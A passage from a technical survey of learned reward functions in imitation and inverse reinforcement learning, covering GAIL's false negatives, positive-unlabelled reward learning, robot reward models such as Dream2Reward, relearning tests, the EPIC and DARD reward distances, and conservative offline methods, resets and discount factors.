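| GoToLocal | about 2,000 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal | 125,000 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc | about 5,500 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| PickupLoc | 354,000 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal | about 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
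| PutNextLocal | 250,000 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Removing the false negatives raised GAIL's success rate by 38 to 47 points with the small datasets, but by at most 2.5 points with the large ones. This fits the explanation above, because a discriminator can memorise irrelevant details of 2,000 demonstrations more easily than those of 125,000.

Removing successes from the negative samples requires the true reward, so it is useful only for diagnosis. To fix the problem, the training code replaces each attempt's instruction with a random different one before using the attempt as a negative sample. An attempt that correctly reaches the yellow key almost certainly fails at "go to the red ball", so the negative label is now right.

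If the swapped-in instruction names an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can recognise the fake from the first image and ignore what the agent does. Żołna and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator, trained to distinguish complete expert demonstrations from ones cut short, and averaged the two rewards. The combination exceeded 99% on all three tasks with an eighth of the demonstrations that cloning needed.

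On PutNextLocal, the remedy did far better than removing the successes, so correcting false labels can't explain all of the remedy's gain. Swapped instructions also force the discriminator to use the instruction.

In another version, the negative samples were expert demonstrations with swapped instructions, and the discriminator was never trained on the agent's attempts. With the full PutNextLocal dataset and no additional discriminator, this version succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited this gap in the discriminator's training. Adding the discriminator for unfinished demonstrations raised the success rate to 99.6%. ReWiND's wrong-instruction samples also come only from recorded videos, so they may leave a similar gap.

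The size of these gains may not carry over to a humanoid or a robot hand, because BabyAI has a small set of discrete actions and gives a reward once per episode.

### Treating the agent's data as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, correct for false negatives without knowing which attempts succeeded. They assume that a share η of the agent's data is good and the rest is bad. Write ℓ = −ln(1 − D) for the loss that pushes the discriminator's output D down. Its average over the agent's data is then

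E_agent[ℓ] = η E_good[ℓ] + (1 − η) E_bad[ℓ]

The discriminator should be low only on the bad part, but nobody has labelled it. If the agent's good behaviour has the same distribution as the expert's, the expert data can stand in for the good part. Rearranging gives

(1 − η) E_bad[ℓ] = E_agent[ℓ] − η E_expert[ℓ]

Everything on the right side is available. *Positive-unlabelled* learning adds the usual term that pushes D up on expert data, which gives the full loss:

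L = η E_expert[−ln D] + E_agent[ℓ] − η E_expert[ℓ]

For example, suppose 30% of the agent's data is good, and D is 0.8 on good behaviour and 0.1 on bad. The loss ℓ is then 1.61 on the good data and 0.11 on the bad, so the agent's average loss is 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.7 × 0.11 = 0.56. About 0.48 of this comes from good behaviour, and GAIL would train D to reduce it. The correction subtracts this 0.48, leaving only the 0.08 from bad behaviour.

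If a flexible network overfits, this formula can give a negative loss. Suppose D is 0.99 on all the expert data and 0.01 on all the agent's data, with η set to 0.5. The estimated loss on bad behaviour is then 0.01 − 0.5 × 4.61 = −2.29, although an average of positive losses can't be negative. If half of the agent's data resembled the expert's, no discriminator could separate the two so well. Xu and Denil therefore stop this part of the loss from falling below zero, or below a small negative limit that allows for random variation between batches. Once it reaches that limit, separating the agent from the expert further doesn't reduce it.

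The correction matters mainly when data are limited. At a state with expert occupancy ρE and agent occupancy ρπ, the loss puts a weight of ηρE on −ln D and ρπ − ηρE on −ln(1 − D). The best output is therefore

D = ηρE / ρπ

as long as this is no more than 1. GAIL's best output is ρE/(ρE + ρπ). Both increase with ρE/ρπ, so ideal discriminators of either kind would rank states in the same order. Xu and Denil present the method as a cure for overfitting, and report that it beat a strengthened version of GAIL by a large margin in tests that included two robot manipulation tasks with camera images. Orsini and colleagues' finding that it was the best regulariser with human demonstrations also fits this account.

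### When the assumed share is wrong

The true value of η is usually unknown. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) set it to 0.5 in all its experiments. In an offline dataset, the true share at least stays constant. For an online agent, it starts near 0 and may approach 1, so a fixed value is wrong for most of training.

If the assumed share of good behaviour is too low, some of the false-negative problem remains. Suppose 80% of the agent's behaviour is good but the formula uses 0.5. At a state that the agent visits only in good attempts, the agent's occupancy is 0.8ρE, so D is 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 when it should be 1.

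If the assumed share is too high, bad behaviour gets too much reward. Suppose 20% of the agent's behaviour is good, and one posture accounts for 2% of both the expert's and the agent's occupancy. Only 20% of the agent's visits to that posture belong to good behaviour, but with an assumed share of 0.5 the formula gives D = 0.5.

Even the correct share doesn't help when the agent succeeds in a way the expert never does. If the expert always picks up a cup by the handle and the agent learns to hold it by the rim, the expert's occupancy is zero for the rim grasp. D is then zero for any η, so the successful grasp remains a false negative.

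Another approach is to use only the agent data most likely to be bad. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) trains a positive-unlabelled discriminator on a mixed dataset, uses it to select "safe" negative samples, and trains a second discriminator on those. The selection probably discards many near misses, such as a grasp that slips at the last moment, because they look the most like success. A reward trained this way may therefore be least reliable on near misses, which make up most of a competent agent's mistakes.

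### Robot reward models and human rankings

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robot reward models need recordings of failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour. Public datasets contain few of these, partly because researchers who train policies by imitation filter them out. To show the consequences, Tian and colleagues tested three reward models that score a video against a written instruction:

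- ReWiND, trained on Open X-Embodiment data with synthetic failures.
- GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to estimate progress.
- Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress.

The videos came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues compared every pair of attempts at the same task that had different human scores, and checked whether the model gave a higher total reward to the attempt that the human preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

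The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks. Accuracy fell to the low to mid 60s for pouring and turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. In a separate recording, a robot had to lift a lid onto the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept assigning high rewards because the lid was still approaching the table.

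Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, but not on the hardest ones. The largest gains, about 10% even on pouring and tool use, came from videos with a reward for every time step. To get these rewards, they had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference.

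These results are weaker evidence for failure data than the paper's title suggests. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. All the added examples were failures, so videos of successes might have helped too. Tian and colleagues also measured only rankings and trained no policy, so they don't show that a reward with better rankings leads to a better agent, or that its rankings stay accurate once an agent starts to exploit it.

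Tian and colleagues argue that having a reward model estimate its own uncertainty would not remove the need to record failures, because nobody can measure how often the model scores bad behaviour as good without examples of bad behaviour.

### Dream2Reward: no failures at all

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses only successful demonstrations, with no synthetic failures. Its model compares what the robot does with a prediction of what should happen next. A frozen image network turns each frame into a list of numbers. A second network uses four past frames and the instruction to predict what that list will be half a second later if the task is going well. Subtracting the starting list from the predicted one gives the expected change, v. The actual change over the same half second is u.

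The reward combines the direction and the size of the change. Direction is the cosine of the angle between u and v, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. Size agreement is

m = exp(−|ln(‖u‖/‖v‖)|)

which is 1 if the two changes are equally large and 0.5 if one is twice the other. The reward is

r = cos(u, v) × m − 0.3(1 − m)

and always stays between −1 and 1. If the scene changes in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.9, but only half as much as expected, the reward is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. If the robot stalls and the change is 1% of the expected size, the reward is about −0.29. Moving in the opposite direction at the right speed earns −1.

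Instead of using negative samples, the formula assumes that any departure from the predicted change is bad. Like the decay rules in SR-Reward, this assumption is sensible for most mistakes but can penalise a valid alternative. If demonstrators pass an obstacle on either side, the model still makes a single prediction, because it always starts from the same random noise. A robot that takes the other side may then get a low reward, even though no negative samples were used.

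### What the Dream2Reward tests measured

Zhang and colleagues first used 400 real-robot trajectories to measure the chance that each learned reward scores a random success higher than a random failure. It was 0.95 for Dream2Reward, 0.93 for ROBOMETER (a model trained on progress and on comparisons between trajectories), and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine.

The dataset's composition makes the first two scores less impressive. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A model that recognised human demonstrations but couldn't tell the policy's successes from its failures would still score 200/234 + 0.5 × 34/234, or about 0.93.

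The policy experiments are more informative. Agents were trained from scratch in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave, with five seeds per task. Those trained on Dream2Reward reached nearly full success on both tasks, while those trained on Robo-Dopamine learned neither. On the microwave task, the 20% of checkpoints with the highest learned reward had a true success rate of 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine and 100% for Dream2Reward.

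On a real robot, Zhang and colleagues started from a cloned policy and used each reward to improve it offline. The table pools 50 attempts at each of four tasks.

| Training signal | Successes in 200 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 34 | 17% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 | 22.5% |
| ROBOMETER | 56 | 28% |
| Dream2Reward | 69 | 34.5% |

The improvement over cloning is too large to be chance, but the lead over ROBOMETER is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The reward model didn't need failures, but the agent still learned from offline data that included failed attempts by the cloned policy.

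### Do the two results conflict?

Both papers found that Robo-Dopamine gives high rewards to failures on real robots, and both attribute this to rewards that track apparent progress. They disagree about how to fix it. Tian and colleagues want to collect failures, while Dream2Reward gets useful rewards by changing what the model measures.

The kinds of failure may explain much of the difference. The examples in *Dream2Reward* are mostly stalled grasps, drops and collisions that interrupt the movement, which change the direction or size of the motion. But a lid that brushes a bowl on its way to the table moves almost as it should, so the reward may barely fall. Telling a harmless deviation from a harmful one requires knowing what people object to, and successful demonstrations contain little information about that.

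Dream2Reward scored RoboArena attempts at 40 tasks, and 74.5% of the steps in poorly rated attempts fell below a neutral level, set at each task's median. But about half of all steps would fall below the median even if the reward ignored quality. The test also didn't compare pairs of attempts or report tool use separately. A direct comparison would score Dream2Reward on the human rankings Tian and colleagues used, then add recorded failures to its training and check whether its rankings for tool use improve.

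## How can a learned reward be tested?

Tests that use rankings of recorded attempts or noisy copies of demonstrations check a reward only on existing behaviour, so they can't show what an agent will do once it maximises that reward. Most papers therefore report the true return of the agent that trained alongside the reward. That return depends on every version of the reward used to train the agent, but only the last version is kept, so the return doesn't test that version alone.

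Suppose a humanoid first learns to crawl, and the discriminator responds by giving crawling a low reward. Once the humanoid learns to walk, the discriminator gets no new examples of crawling, so later updates can gradually undo the low reward. This may never affect the walking agent, because it changes its policy in small steps, but a new agent that starts on the floor may crawl forever.

This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the learned reward to train a different body or to train with a better algorithm, but not to someone who only wants the policy.

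### Training new agents on a frozen reward

Relearning, which trains a new agent from scratch on the frozen reward, tests that final version on its own. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes this test fail. Their rewards came from preferences between pairs of short recordings, not from demonstrations. A simulated judge, which knew the true reward, preferred recording A to recording B with probability

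P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total true rewards of the two recordings. A network learned rewards that made the judge's choices likely, the agent trained on those rewards, and its new behaviour supplied recordings for the next round. On HalfCheetah there were 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons in total.

McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward. More training raised the first agent's true return but lowered that of the new agents, so choosing a reward by the first agent's return alone would have selected the worst one for retraining.

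They attribute this to the range of behavior the recordings cover. With 8 million steps, the first agent trains for about 160,000 steps per round, compared with 20,000 in the shortest setting, so it already runs well when it makes most of the recordings. In an example dataset from the longest setting, the recordings were concentrated at high true rewards, while one from the shortest setting covered the range much more evenly. The network may then overfit to good running and give poor guidance to an agent that can't run yet. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment changed the length of training and didn't directly change the mix of recordings.

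The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 gridworld, where the new agents' returns stayed about the same with longer training. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the first agent either finds the best policy in every round, so a new agent does equally well, or explores too little for reward learning to work.

### Averaging five reward networks

A larger gridworld did produce failures. A wall with a narrow gap divides it into two halves, and the agent earns reward for staying in the "inside" half. The first agents mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outside half, and single reward networks sometimes assigned very high rewards there. Across 20 seeds, some new agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no reward.

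McKinney and colleagues then trained a *reward ensemble* of five networks, each on a resampled version of the data, and used the average of their outputs as the reward. Every new agent did at least as well as the corresponding first agent, and the first agents' performance hardly changed. The researchers computed the new agents' policies directly from the learned reward, so the earlier failures weren't caused by a training algorithm that got stuck.

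Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose the inside reward is 1 and one network outputs 3 for an outside cell where the other four output 0. An agent trained on that network alone would leave, but the average is 0.6, so an agent trained on the ensemble would stay. If the five networks' errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, averaging reduces that standard deviation to 45% of its value for a single network. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five share, such as a trend that every network extrapolates in the same direction. McKinney and colleagues also warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

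### Retraining on rewards from demonstrations

Results for inverse reinforcement learning depend heavily on the method. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) use a discriminator only to estimate how much more often the expert visits a state than the agent does. That estimate updates a separate reward network, which doesn't have to become flat when the agent matches the expert. They learned rewards from one expert trajectory per task, then trained new agents to convergence on the frozen rewards. The table shows true return as a share of the expert's for f-IRL, averaged over its three versions, and for a maximum-likelihood method.

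| Task | f-IRL, first agent | f-IRL, new agent | Maximum likelihood, first agent | Maximum likelihood, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The new agents did about as well as the first ones or better, perhaps because they trained on a finished reward instead of a changing one. With AIRL's reward, a new HalfCheetah agent scored −0.03, but the first agent had scored only 0.19. AIRL's first agents failed almost completely on the other tasks, so Ni and colleagues didn't train new agents on them.

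In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found much worse results for GAIL-style rewards, even with 100 expert trajectories and no change of environment. New Ant agents earned a negative return, and new Hopper, Walker and Humanoid agents stopped improving well below the expert's level. Sapora and colleagues attribute this to the way modern methods such as GAIL and AIRL save computation, by improving the policy only slightly between reward updates. In the older nested procedure, each round was already a relearning test.

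Three changes made the frozen rewards much more useful. The discriminator kept training on the agent's entire history, which addresses the forgotten crawl. The reward was the average from five discriminators, each with its own policy. The code also occasionally reset a policy to random weights, so that the discriminators trained again on the behaviour of an untrained policy.

Even after these changes, new agents learned slowly on Walker and Ant. Potential shaping can greatly affect how quickly an agent finds the best policy, and inverse reinforcement learning doesn't favour the version of a reward that is easy to learn from. Sapora and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a helpful shaping term, trying 64 candidates in each of 300 generations. With the resulting term, new agents matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. A short retraining test can therefore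 reject a reward that is sound but slow to learn from.

Changing the physics makes the test harder. Ni and colleagues moved their rewards to an Ant with two disabled legs, where new agents earned 141 with f-IRL and 146 with maximum likelihood, compared with 316 with the true reward. On the original body, agents trained on either learned reward had earned about 80% of the expert's return. In the corresponding test by Zeng and colleagues, an agent trained on a reward from IQ-Learn, another imitation method, earned −1. They attribute this to the reward's dependence on the expert's actions and the original dynamics. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) still uses both retraining and transfer tests on simulated bodies.

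### Wrong verdicts from retraining

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways in which judging a learned reward by the agent trained on it can mislead. The training algorithm may fail to optimise a good reward, which makes the reward look bad. A bad reward can also look good if its errors concern outcomes that the agent can avoid. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly chooses A. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads the agent to choose C, the user's least preferred outcome.

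The measurement can also be wrong. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) tested how well a simulated humanoid, trained on a hand-written reward, recovered from pushes. All the simulated robots restarted together, so the push hit them all at about the same point in their stride. From one side, 88% fell after a push of 0.5 metres per second but only 50% after a push of 2 metres per second. Testing more robots would have made these figures more precise without correcting the error. With randomly timed pushes, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily from 3% to 47% over the same range.

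Random actions during training caused another false reading. A measure of how high the robot lifted its foot reached 61–69% of the target, but only because noise in the ankle tipped the foot onto its toe. Without the noise, the policy didn't lift the foot at all.

### EPIC: comparing two rewards directly

Gleave and colleagues avoid training an agent altogether. Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes shaping from each reward by replacing R with

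C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. To check that this works, take a reward that consists only of shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and write m for the average of Φ. The four terms become

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s′)] + [Φ(s) − γm] + [γm − γ²m] = 0

Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same C. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that learning a reward close to any shaped version of the true one is enough for imitation.

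The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two versions of C over a chosen set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change its correlation ρ with another reward. The distance between two rewards, √(1 − ρ)/√2, is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a distance of 0.01 requires a correlation of 0.9998.

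For finite sets of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal under the learned reward has

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K is a coverage ratio, taken for the two optimal policies over the chosen transitions. With K = 1, ‖R‖ = 1, γ = 0.99 and D = 0.1, the bound is 160, although a policy that earned 1 at every step would have a return of only 100. So the bound shows that regret vanishes as D approaches 0, but a distance of 0.1 guarantees little.

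A learned reward can also be a small distance from the true reward and still contain a disastrous error. In the earlier robot example, the learned reward is too high by 1 when the robot lies on its back, in 0.1% of the sampled states, and exact otherwise. The agent never gets up, but if the reward depends only on the state and the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is about 0.994 and D is about 0.05.

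In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that EPIC's measure of regret misses what matters in practice. Under their definition of regret, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. Their alternative distances provide both, but they depend on the environment's dynamics, and the proofs assume finite sets of states and actions.

### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

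EPIC combines randomly chosen states, so it asks the reward network about impossible events, such as a home robot that jumps across a room in one step. No training data constrain the answer. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the physics to choose the next states:

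C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a possible successor of s, and S″ is a possible successor of s′. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but these states are much closer together than EPIC's random pairs. The final step computes the same correlation distance.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm with two action dimensions moves its tip to a goal. They learned one reward directly from numerical labels and another from preferences, then trained an agent on each. They computed the distances below on transitions from random actions.

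| Reward | True return of trained agent | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 82.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 82.3 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| Learned from preferences | 32.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 |

EPIC places the preference reward closer to the true reward, although its agent did far worse. But the gap between the two EPIC distances is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so EPIC may be unable to distinguish these rewards. DARD ranks them correctly, and the difference in distance is clear but small, so it does not indicate that one agent will lose more than half the return.

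DARD's accuracy depends on its model of the physics. In Reacher, the reward jumps when the arm's tip comes within a set distance of the goal. An expert's arm spends most of its time near that boundary, so a tiny error in the tip's predicted position can change the reward. Wulfe and colleagues found that their learned model tended to predict movements that were too large, because training by squared error puts little weight on very small ones. The predicted tip was often clearly outside the boundary, where rewards are easier to estimate. As a result, the DARD distance for the reward learned from labels fell from 0.184 with the real simulator to 0.143 with the learned model. This makes the reward look better than it is, though the ranking of the rewards stayed the same.

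A model can also leave out rare events. If it never predicts a car crash, two rewards that disagree only about crashes may look identical unless the recorded data contain crashes.

Short time steps cause a different problem. When one step barely changes the reward, DARD mostly compares noise. On a maze task, the DARD distance for a learned reward fell from 0.195 to 0.016 when Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times longer, but robot control usually needs short steps. Having many action dimensions also increases the computation required. The DARD calculation for Reacher used a grid of 16 actions, with four values in each of two dimensions. The same grid for Humanoid's 17 dimensions would have about 17 billion actions. Random sampling would require less computation but would leave most of that space unexamined.

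### Errors that only a stronger optimiser finds

| Test | True reward | Simulator or dynamics model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained alongside the reward | needed | simulator | low rewards that the final version has lost |
| New agents on the frozen reward | needed | simulator | errors that these agents don't find |
| New agents under changed physics | needed | second simulator | errors that matter only under other physics |
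| EPIC | needed, or a trusted substitute | neither | large errors on rare transitions |
| DARD | needed, or a trusted substitute | dynamics model | the same, plus events the model never predicts |
| Human rankings of recordings | not needed | neither | behaviour absent from the recordings |
| Demonstrations with added noise | not needed | neither | smooth, realistic mistakes |

Roboticists rarely have the true reward, so Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute for it on a much larger set of human data. EPIC distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. Someone still has to establish the 0.05 bound, and the large dataset may lack the same rare states as the small one.

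Even when the true reward is available, a few successes among newly trained agents are weak evidence that a learned reward works. If five out of five agents succeed, the real failure rate could be as high as 45%, since at that rate all five would still succeed about 5% of the time. Even a precise failure rate applies only to the algorithm and training budget tested. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, cited by McKinney and colleagues, found that larger policy networks trained on flawed hand-written rewards sometimes earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

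Longer training, larger networks and different algorithms would make retraining a harder test. If the learned return kept rising while the true return fell, this would show that the agent was exploiting an error in the reward. Even if this didn't happen, a stronger agent might still find errors to exploit. McKinney and colleagues say one reason to want a reusable reward is to train with a more powerful algorithm, but their new HalfCheetah agents used the same algorithm and settings as the first ones.

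## How can an agent be made less sensitive to reward error?

A stronger optimiser may find reward errors that every test missed, so it is worth limiting what the remaining errors can cost. The regret inequality shows where to intervene:

regret ≤ (E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]) / (1 − γ) + δ

The two averages are the reward errors over the states that the agent and the best policy visit, and δ is the shortfall from imperfect training. Regularising the discriminator and averaging an ensemble of reward networks reduce the reward error itself. Most of the remedies below leave that error in place and change how the agent trains. Each lowers one part of the bound but usually raises another.

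### Staying near the data

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a conservative, offline version of maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. It uses expert demonstrations and a separate set of transitions from policies of any quality. Several neural networks first learn from the transitions to predict the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. The reward and the policy then train together inside this learned model. The agent maximises r̂ − u, where r̂ is the learned reward and u is a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. In one version, u is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.

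Subtracting u changes the reward error from e to e − u. Leaving aside errors in the learned physics, the inequality becomes

regret ≤ (E_π̂[e − u] − E_π*[e] + E_π*[u]) / (1 − γ) + δ

The penalty u therefore targets the error e where the agent goes. If u is at least as large as e everywhere the agent goes, the agent's own term in the bound can't be positive. But the penalty also raises the bound through E_π*[u], its average along the best policy's path. At γ = 0.99, an average of 0.02 adds 2 to the bound.

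This drawback is small if the transitions cover the best policy's behaviour. For finite sets of states and actions, Zeng and colleagues proved that the transitions only need to cover what the expert does, not everything the robot could do. But u measures uncertainty about the physics, not about the reward. If the transitions include thousands of crawling steps, the penalty for crawling is small, even if no expert ever crawled.

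The tests used 5,000 expert demonstrations and six random seeds. The transitions came from a mediocre policy ("medium"), from the data that policy had collected while learning ("replay"), or from a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour ("mixed"). The table gives the average return as a percentage of the expert's. ValueDICE is another imitation method.

| Task | Cloning | ValueDICE | Conservative, medium | Conservative, replay | Conservative, mixed |
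|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37 | 9 | 63 | 76 | 92 |
| Hopper | 80 | 88 | 70 | 87 | 95 |
| Walker2d | 43 | 59 | 74 | 74 | 78 |

The conservative method had the highest return in six of the nine settings when the comparison also included CLARE, a rival model-based method. It came second or lower in all three Hopper settings, though two of those gaps were negligible. As the theory predicts, its scores were highest with the mixed transitions, which cover the expert's behaviour best. Cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert data, so part of its advantage over them comes from having more data. The comparison did not include the method without its penalty, so it can't show how much the penalty contributed.

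Reusing such a reward requires some care, because the method fits r̂ − u, not r̂, to the expert's behaviour. In the earlier example of a humanoid that steps 80% of the time and leans otherwise, the rewards for the two options had to differ by 1.39. If stepping has a penalty of 0.3 and leaning has none, the learned rewards must differ by 1.69. An agent that trains on them without the penalty will step 84% of the time.

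### Starting episodes from chosen states

Even with a perfect reward, δ is large if the agent never finds good behaviour. An agent that starts every episode at the entrance of a maze may need a very large number of attempts to reach the goal once. If the simulator can start episodes at states from the expert's demonstrations, some will start close to the goal, and the agent can learn the last part of the route first. These *resets* reduce δ for a given amount of training.

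The drawback of resets is that the agent practises from states it may not reach by itself. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and the agent makes a serious mistake with probability ε at each step. A mistake can lose all the remaining reward, so the expected loss can grow in proportion to H²ε. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning Without Compounding Errors*, by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, reports that earlier reset methods were exponentially faster than traditional inverse reinforcement learning but had this error, which is quadratic in H.

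*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), the final version of that work, considers agents that can't copy the expert exactly, perhaps because the robot has shorter legs or fewer sensors. It starts from a negative result by Jia and colleagues. They showed that for tasks with H steps and two actions per step, and for any number of policies C up to 2^H, there are cases where every algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to C to come within 1/4 of the optimum. The queries can go to a simulator or to an expert who reveals the long-term value of any action. With 30 steps, C can be about a billion. So no method can guarantee efficient learning on every task where the agent can't copy the expert exactly.

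Resets can still work under a condition called *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. The condition compares two average gains in long-term return over the agent's current policy, measured under the learned reward at the states the expert visits. The first is the gain from taking the best action in each state. The second is the largest gain that any single policy available to the agent could achieve. The gap between the two must stay small for every policy and reward that could arise in training. An agent can meet this condition even if it can't match the expert's actions.

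Write ε_Π for the largest gap, ε for the error in each policy update, n for the number of reward updates and |R| for the number of candidate rewards. With unlimited expert data, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

expert's return − agent's return ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R| / n)

More training can reduce the last two terms, but not the first. Because the return is at most H, the bound is useful only if all three terms are much smaller than H. For a task with 1,000 steps and a million candidate rewards, limiting each term to 50 requires ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.00005 and about 5,500 reward updates.

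The experiments compared three choices of starting state: the task's normal start, the expert's states, and other states chosen to suit the agent. In D4RL's large ant maze, resetting the agent to states from the expert's short trajectories, which were more concentrated around the goals, worked about as well as using all the expert's trajectories. Resetting to states from the long trajectories failed. In a smaller maze, a block closed the expert's route to the agent. The only interactive method that solved this task reset the agent to states from another policy, which had used the open route.

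The researchers also changed the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges on several simulated bodies, so they could not reset the learner to the expert's states. Training sped up when they reset it to states from a good policy for its own body. Such a policy may not exist for a new robot, though, and physical robots can't switch instantly to an arbitrary posture in mid-stride.

The additional recordings affect only where episodes start. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues keep them out of the reward's training data, since treating mediocre behaviour as expert would train the reward to score it highly. They also give a strict condition under which mixing the recordings with expert states is guaranteed to help. With 100 expert pairs, 9,900 additional pairs, a million policies, a million rewards and 95% confidence, the policy that produced the recordings must visit every expert state at least 68% as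 often as the expert does. The successful experiments show that resets can help even when this condition is far from met.

### Shortening the horizon

A smaller discount factor reduces 1/(1 − γ), which multiplies the reward error. It also makes the agent short-sighted. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this trade-off for a finite set of states S. Suppose the expert's discount factor is γ₀, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner has N expert state–action pairs. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the loss from learning and training with a smaller γ is at most

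2/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(|S||Π_γ|/p) / 2N ) + (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term comes from estimating the reward with limited data, and the second from short-sightedness. The table shows both for γ₀ = 0.99, with the square root held at 0.01.

| Training γ | Reward estimation | Short-sightedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 90 | 92 |
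| 0.96 | 12.5 | 75 | 87.5 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

An intermediate value gives the lowest total, but the highest possible return is 100, so even under the best bound the agent could lose most of it. The formula shows why a shorter horizon might help, but an engineer can't use it to choose the value.

One step of the argument is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues claim that |Π_γ| grows from a single policy at γ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ approaches 1, so a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to overfit with. Their definition counts every policy that is optimal for some reward, and the reward may depend on the action. A reward of 1 for a policy's own actions and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at any γ. The count is therefore the same for every γ, and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is the only remaining reason to shorten the horizon.

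The experimental evidence for lowering the discount factor is stronger. Xu and colleagues tested two older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms on four kinds of gridworld, two with sparse rewards and two with denser ones. They learned a reward at each of 20 discount factors from 80% of the expert data, then kept the discount factor whose policy best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20%. A roboticist could do the same, since this method doesn't require the true reward. The chosen policies matched the expert in more states than policies trained at 0.99. The selection alone doesn't show that a lower discount factor is better, because all 20 candidates were below 0.99.

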